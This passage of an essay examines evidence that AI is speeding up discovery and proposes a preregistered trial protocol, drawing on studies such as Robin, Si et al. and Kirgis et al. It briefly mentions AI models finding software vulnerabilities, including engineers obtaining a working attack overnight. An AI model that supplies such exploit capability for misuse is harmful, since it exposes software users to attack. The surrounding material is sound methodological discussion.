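Reports that credit AI don't account for the whole rise. In under half a year, cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had 21 reports with no AI credit, more than twice the total for 2025. Some of the people who made them may have used AI without saying so. METR also suggests that people may be spending more on the search, including on traditional methods, because they fear what AI could find.

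The extra discoveries may also matter less than earlier ones. Of the 15 cURL reports credited to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company Vulncheck reports that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number attackers were known to have used rose 10%. Attackers can take months or years to use a flaw, so that gap may narrow.

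The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but a paper need not contain a discovery. Lists of problems that mathematicians drew up beforehand are a better measure, because nobody could choose the problems after seeing which ones AI had solved. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100, of which people solved 13 between 2019 and 2025. METR names three more that have been fully or partly solved since he last revised the list in December 2025, two of them with AI involved. At the earlier rate, one would expect about 1.2 solutions by mid-August, and three or more would occur by chance about 11% of the time. METR rightly calls the evidence from such lists weak.

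A large enough change can show up even in a very short list. When METR wrote, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 26 years. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs then came within 11 weeks of each other. If both proofs hold, chance is not a plausible explanation for two solutions so close together.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient methods. It examined seven series, including the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model. This is surprising because, in January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported improving on the best known result for all five optimisation problems they tried, at little cost. METR considers it plausible that AI companies are keeping such improvements secret, in which case the public record understates the change.

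AI agents collected and analysed METR's data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. Its count of solved Erdős problems also rises in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for that, so a rise in 2026 could likewise have causes other than AI.

The rate also doesn't show how anyone reached an answer. People often report that they gave a model only a general instruction. For instance, Anthropic says engineers with no security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find vulnerabilities overnight and had a working attack by morning. METR points out that experts may still have contributed by choosing the problems, training the model or checking the results.

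Retrieval can also raise the rate, as when models found forgotten solutions to Erdős problems. Such a rise should fade as the forgotten solutions run out. A rise that lasted for years, on problems where specialists had already searched the literature, would be much harder to attribute to retrieval.

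## Designing a trial whose answers are new to the world

Disputes over claimed discoveries are hard to settle because nobody kept the right records beforehand. In a *prospective trial*, testers choose questions that nobody has answered and record the system's answers in a dated register before a proof, an experiment or an observation shows which answers are correct.

Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis happened to go through these stages because he published it before anyone tested it. But one success can't show how often a method succeeds, and the prospective version of the Einstein Test has the same problem because it asks a system for a single new breakthrough. A trial that asks dozens of smaller questions and counts every answer would show how often a system succeeds. Several studies have tried parts of this design.

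### Human and AI ideas carried out by other researchers

An idea can seem good and still fail when someone tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how often this happens to ideas for research on language models. The ideas came from an earlier study, in which experts wrote some and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the others. Reviewers in that study rated the AI ideas higher.

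Si and colleagues registered their hypotheses and then recruited researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had produced it. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Forty-three researchers finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones, and they worked an average of 103 hours each. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then scored the resulting papers.

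| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, but it is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse. With one average score per idea, none of the differences after execution is statistically significant, so the trial did not confirm the registered hypothesis that the two groups would differ.

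The most useful finding for trial design is that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so expert ratings of untested ideas are a poor substitute for testing them. The scores themselves are weak evidence about current systems because the model dates from 2024.

### A drug proposal tested in the laboratory

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports biology laboratory tests of proposals from an AI system of the same name. The system is a set of language-model agents built by the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse. Its task was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina engulfs and breaks down waste from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make this layer engulf more waste. It reviewed about 400 papers, suggested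 30 existing drugs or other compounds and ranked them.

Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five on cultured cells. One of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased engulfing. After analysing the results, Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

Robin made its proposals before the tests, as a prospective trial requires, but the estimated size of the effect depended on who analysed the data. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both suggest that the drug works in these cells, but a trial needs a method of analysis that is fixed in advance.

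The experiment also lacked a comparison to show how good Robin's choices were. The researchers tested only Robin's highest-ranked candidates in the first round, so we don't know whether the other 25, or five drugs chosen by an eye specialist, would have done as well. The number of failures is also unclear, because the preprint reports that the first round tested five candidates, while FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), reports ten.

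Robin's inference has the same structure as Swanson's. One paper had reported that Y-27632 helps these cells engulf material, others had linked poor engulfing to the disease, and Robin connected them. Ghareeb and colleagues write that nobody had proposed treating the dry form of the disease by using ROCK inhibitors to help cells engulf material. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that other scientists responded by discussing earlier work. That work includes *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases* (Yamaguchi, Nakao and colleagues, 2017), a review that covers macular degeneration among several eye diseases.

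A closer precedent appeared six months before the Robin preprint. Catral, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor*, tested a different ROCK inhibitor on the same line of retinal cells and named ROCK as a potential target in macular degeneration. They proposed that it works through autophagy, in which cells break down material already inside them, so Robin may still have been first to propose the engulfing mechanism. But FutureHouse made a broader claim to Tran, that to its knowledge no other group had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration. This is doubtful because, although Catral and colleagues discuss the disease in general, the waste deposits they hoped to reduce are typical of the dry form.

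Nature published the study in May 2026. Rodriques and colleagues report that by then it included a test in primary human cells and a second candidate, KL001, which would work through the cells' daily rhythm. Experiments on cells can't show whether either drug would preserve anyone's sight.

### Unpublished research questions without a short answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for language-model use, additional computing resources for experiments, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers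 as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned promising hypotheses after small, inconclusive tests. In the persona study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same faults.

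The difference between the hypotheses and the finished papers matters when deciding what to register. These agents might have looked almost as good as the human researchers in a trial that scored only the initial hypotheses, but they would have failed one that scored the finished papers.

Kirgis and colleagues recorded every human intervention and released the reviews, along with the detailed logs for the paper that has since become public. Before the runs, they asked twelve collaborators to estimate the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The median estimate was 30%, so the rejections were not certain in advance. However, the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. No human newcomers attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. Most researchers might have failed too, since the original authors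 had spent months on their papers.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a later, much larger experiment in which 936 agents produced 936 papers over 12 weeks, choosing their own hypotheses within broad themes set by people. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty. About 20% introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. Including every agent's paper avoids the selection behind most announcements, but people had chosen which human papers were worth posting. Language models that read only the papers' text gave at least some of the ratings.

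### Predictions made before the results

People and models are easier to compare when both predict the same result. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 73 researchers and 25 language models which characteristics would best predict whether an academic paper discusses racial or gender inequality. The answers came from an analysis of a large sample of papers. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with that analysis, and 0 meant none.

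| What they had to predict | Average researcher | Average model |
|---|---|---|
| Race: single characteristics | 0.411 | 0.416 |
| Gender: single characteristics | 0.578 | 0.624 |
| Race: pairs of characteristics | 0.128 | 0.400 |

The researchers and the models were both close to chance on pairs of characteristics for gender. When Li and colleagues combined the predictions within each group, the researchers did better than the models on single characteristics for race, by 0.584 to 0.475. The researchers disagreed with one another more, so their errors cancelled out more often. A trial should therefore compare a system with a group of experts as well as with individuals.

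Independent raters who didn't know the source also judged the models' theories to be of higher quality. But the models' theories were more complex, and more complex theories did not make more accurate predictions. As in Si and colleagues' trial, high ratings were weak evidence of a good result. The models may also have learned the pattern directly, because papers in the sample could have been in their training data.

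Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a laboratory in which robots test recorded hypotheses about yeast. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the system generated 1,933 hypotheses from about 60,000 known relationships and measurements of the cells' chemistry. The researchers then tested hypotheses involving five amino acids. A Russian report, iXBT's *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), describes one that failed. The system predicted that lysine would make yeast less tolerant of high sugar, but lysine protected the cells. The database records such failures alongside successes. The researchers did not count a prediction as confirmed if a control substance had an effect at least as strong.

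The successes are weaker evidence about language models than they appear, because a program that searches for logical rules produced the hypotheses and GPT-4o later planned the experiments. Anyone reporting a trial has to state which part of the system supplied the answer.

### A protocol

The following protocol combines the best features of these studies with controls they lacked.

1. **Choose the questions before anyone sees an output.** Specialists propose questions they would like answered, and write down what would count as a correct answer and which test will decide it. The organisers remove any that someone has already answered and draw the final list at random, so nobody can favour questions that suit the system. The questions should also be hard to guess. If 60 questions each offered five options, someone guessing would get 15 or more right about one time in five.

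2. **Freeze the system and log everything it opens.** The model, instructions and tools stay the same throughout, and a log records every search and document. In Robin's case, such a log would show whether the system had opened Catral and colleagues' paper. Contributors should not discuss their questions with an AI service that keeps conversations.

3. **Register the answers.** The system gives one final answer to each question, with its reasoning and a result that would prove it wrong. The organisers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. This keeps the answers secret but proves that they existed on that date. A paper published later cannot count as prior art.

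4. **Run the same system without the new evidence.** If the questions come with new data, the organisers add a no-evidence baseline. Here a correct answer need not be retrieval, since the answer may be unpublished. It could also be synthesis from older knowledge or a guess.

5. **Give human experts the same task.** They receive the same questions, data and deadline, and register their answers in the same way. Without them, the tester can't tell a weak system from a set of questions that nobody could answer in the time allowed.

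6. **Search for prior art without knowing who answered.** An editor rewrites the human and AI answers in one style and mixes them. Searchers then look for a source for each, as the experts in Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism study did. They should not be the people who wrote the answers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) mixed AI hypotheses with ones taken from each scientist's own paper, and scientists could presumably recognise their own.

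7. **Verify the answers and publish the failures.** The people who run and analyse the tests don't know the source of each answer either, and they fix their method of analysis beforehand. They test every registered answer if they can afford to, and otherwise a random sample. The final report lists every question, including those whose tests were inconclusive.

The order of the last two steps matters because searchers who already know an answer is correct may look harder for an earlier source, or less hard if they want the trial to produce a discovery.

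### Sixty questions

Suppose testers follow this protocol with 60 questions. The system answers 15 correctly, and the searchers find 4 of those answers in the literature. That leaves 11 apparent discoveries, or 18% of the questions.

Another 60 questions of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different number. A *Wilson interval* is a range of plausible values for the system's underlying success rate. With $n$ questions and an observed rate $\hat p$, the 95% interval is

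$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 11 out of 60, the interval runs from about 11% to 30%. If a system made no discoveries in 60 questions, the interval would still extend up to 6%, whereas the simplest textbook formula would put the success rate at exactly zero.

The searchers have probably missed something as well. If they find 80% of the answers that exist in print, the 4 they found are 80% of about 5, so roughly one of the 11 was also already in print. In general, if a search finds $f$ old answers and detects a share $s$ of those that exist, the expected number it misses is

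$$f \times \frac{1-s}{s}$$

This correction leaves about 10 discoveries, or 17%, with an interval of about 9% to 28%. The result is much less secure if the search is worse.

| Share of existing answers the search finds | Old answers it probably missed | Discoveries left, out of 60 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 | 10.8 |
| 80% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 30% | 9.3 | 1.7 |

To estimate this share, the organisers can secretly add answers that they know are in print. If the searchers trace 16 of 20 such answers, their detection rate is 80%, with an interval of about 58% to 92%. They would then have missed from less than one to about three of the old answers in the trial. This estimate is still optimistic, because the organisers can only add answers they have found themselves, and a forgotten solution in an old exam paper would be harder to trace.

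The correction matters more when the literature search finds many old answers. In DeepMind's sweep of the Erdős problems, 9 of 13 correct answers were already in the literature. If the literature search had found 80% of the existing solutions, about two of the four apparently new answers would also be old.

The comparison with human experts is also uncertain. If the experts made 9 discoveries on the same 60 questions and the system made 11, the difference could easily be chance. The trial would still show that the system could do at least some of what the experts did.

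### What such a trial costs

The human work can be expensive even when the experiments run on computers. Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers to get 43 finished projects. They paid each researcher $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, and $50 for each of 181 reviews. That comes to roughly $123,000 for 43 ideas, not counting computing or the work of people who dropped out. A trial that follows the full protocol would also have to pay human experts to answer the questions and others to search the literature.

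Trials stay small because each question takes so much work. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because reviewing the agents' work took experts days. Measuring a success rate near 18% to within about five percentage points would take around 230 questions, nearly four times as many as in the example.

A trial can also take so long that the system it tested is outdated when the results appear. Si and colleagues gave their researchers three months, and the full report of the fish-oil trial appeared three years after Swanson's paper. When Kirgis and colleagues published their results for Claude Opus 4.8, they were already planning further runs with Opus 5. Organisers can reduce this problem by registering newer models' answers to the same questions while the results remain secret. They would need to check each newer model for leaks, because people may have discussed the questions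 in the meantime.

Limited time and money also push organisers towards questions that are easy to check. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that testing a candidate answer costs almost nothing in mathematics and program search, while a biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. An organiser with a fixed budget could fill the whole list with mathematical conjectures for the price of a few drug trials. The success rate would then be weak evidence of how well the system does in medicine, where checking an answer may take years of observations and still leave it uncertain.

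The problem also exists within a field. Robin's proposals could be tested quickly because cultured cells show within hours whether they engulf more material, but patients need to know whether they will keep their sight. Organisers could reserve some places on the list for questions that are slow or expensive to test, and report those results separately. They should also keep unanswered questions in the published total, because dropping those whose tests failed or ran out of money would make the trial look more successful and favour the easiest fields.
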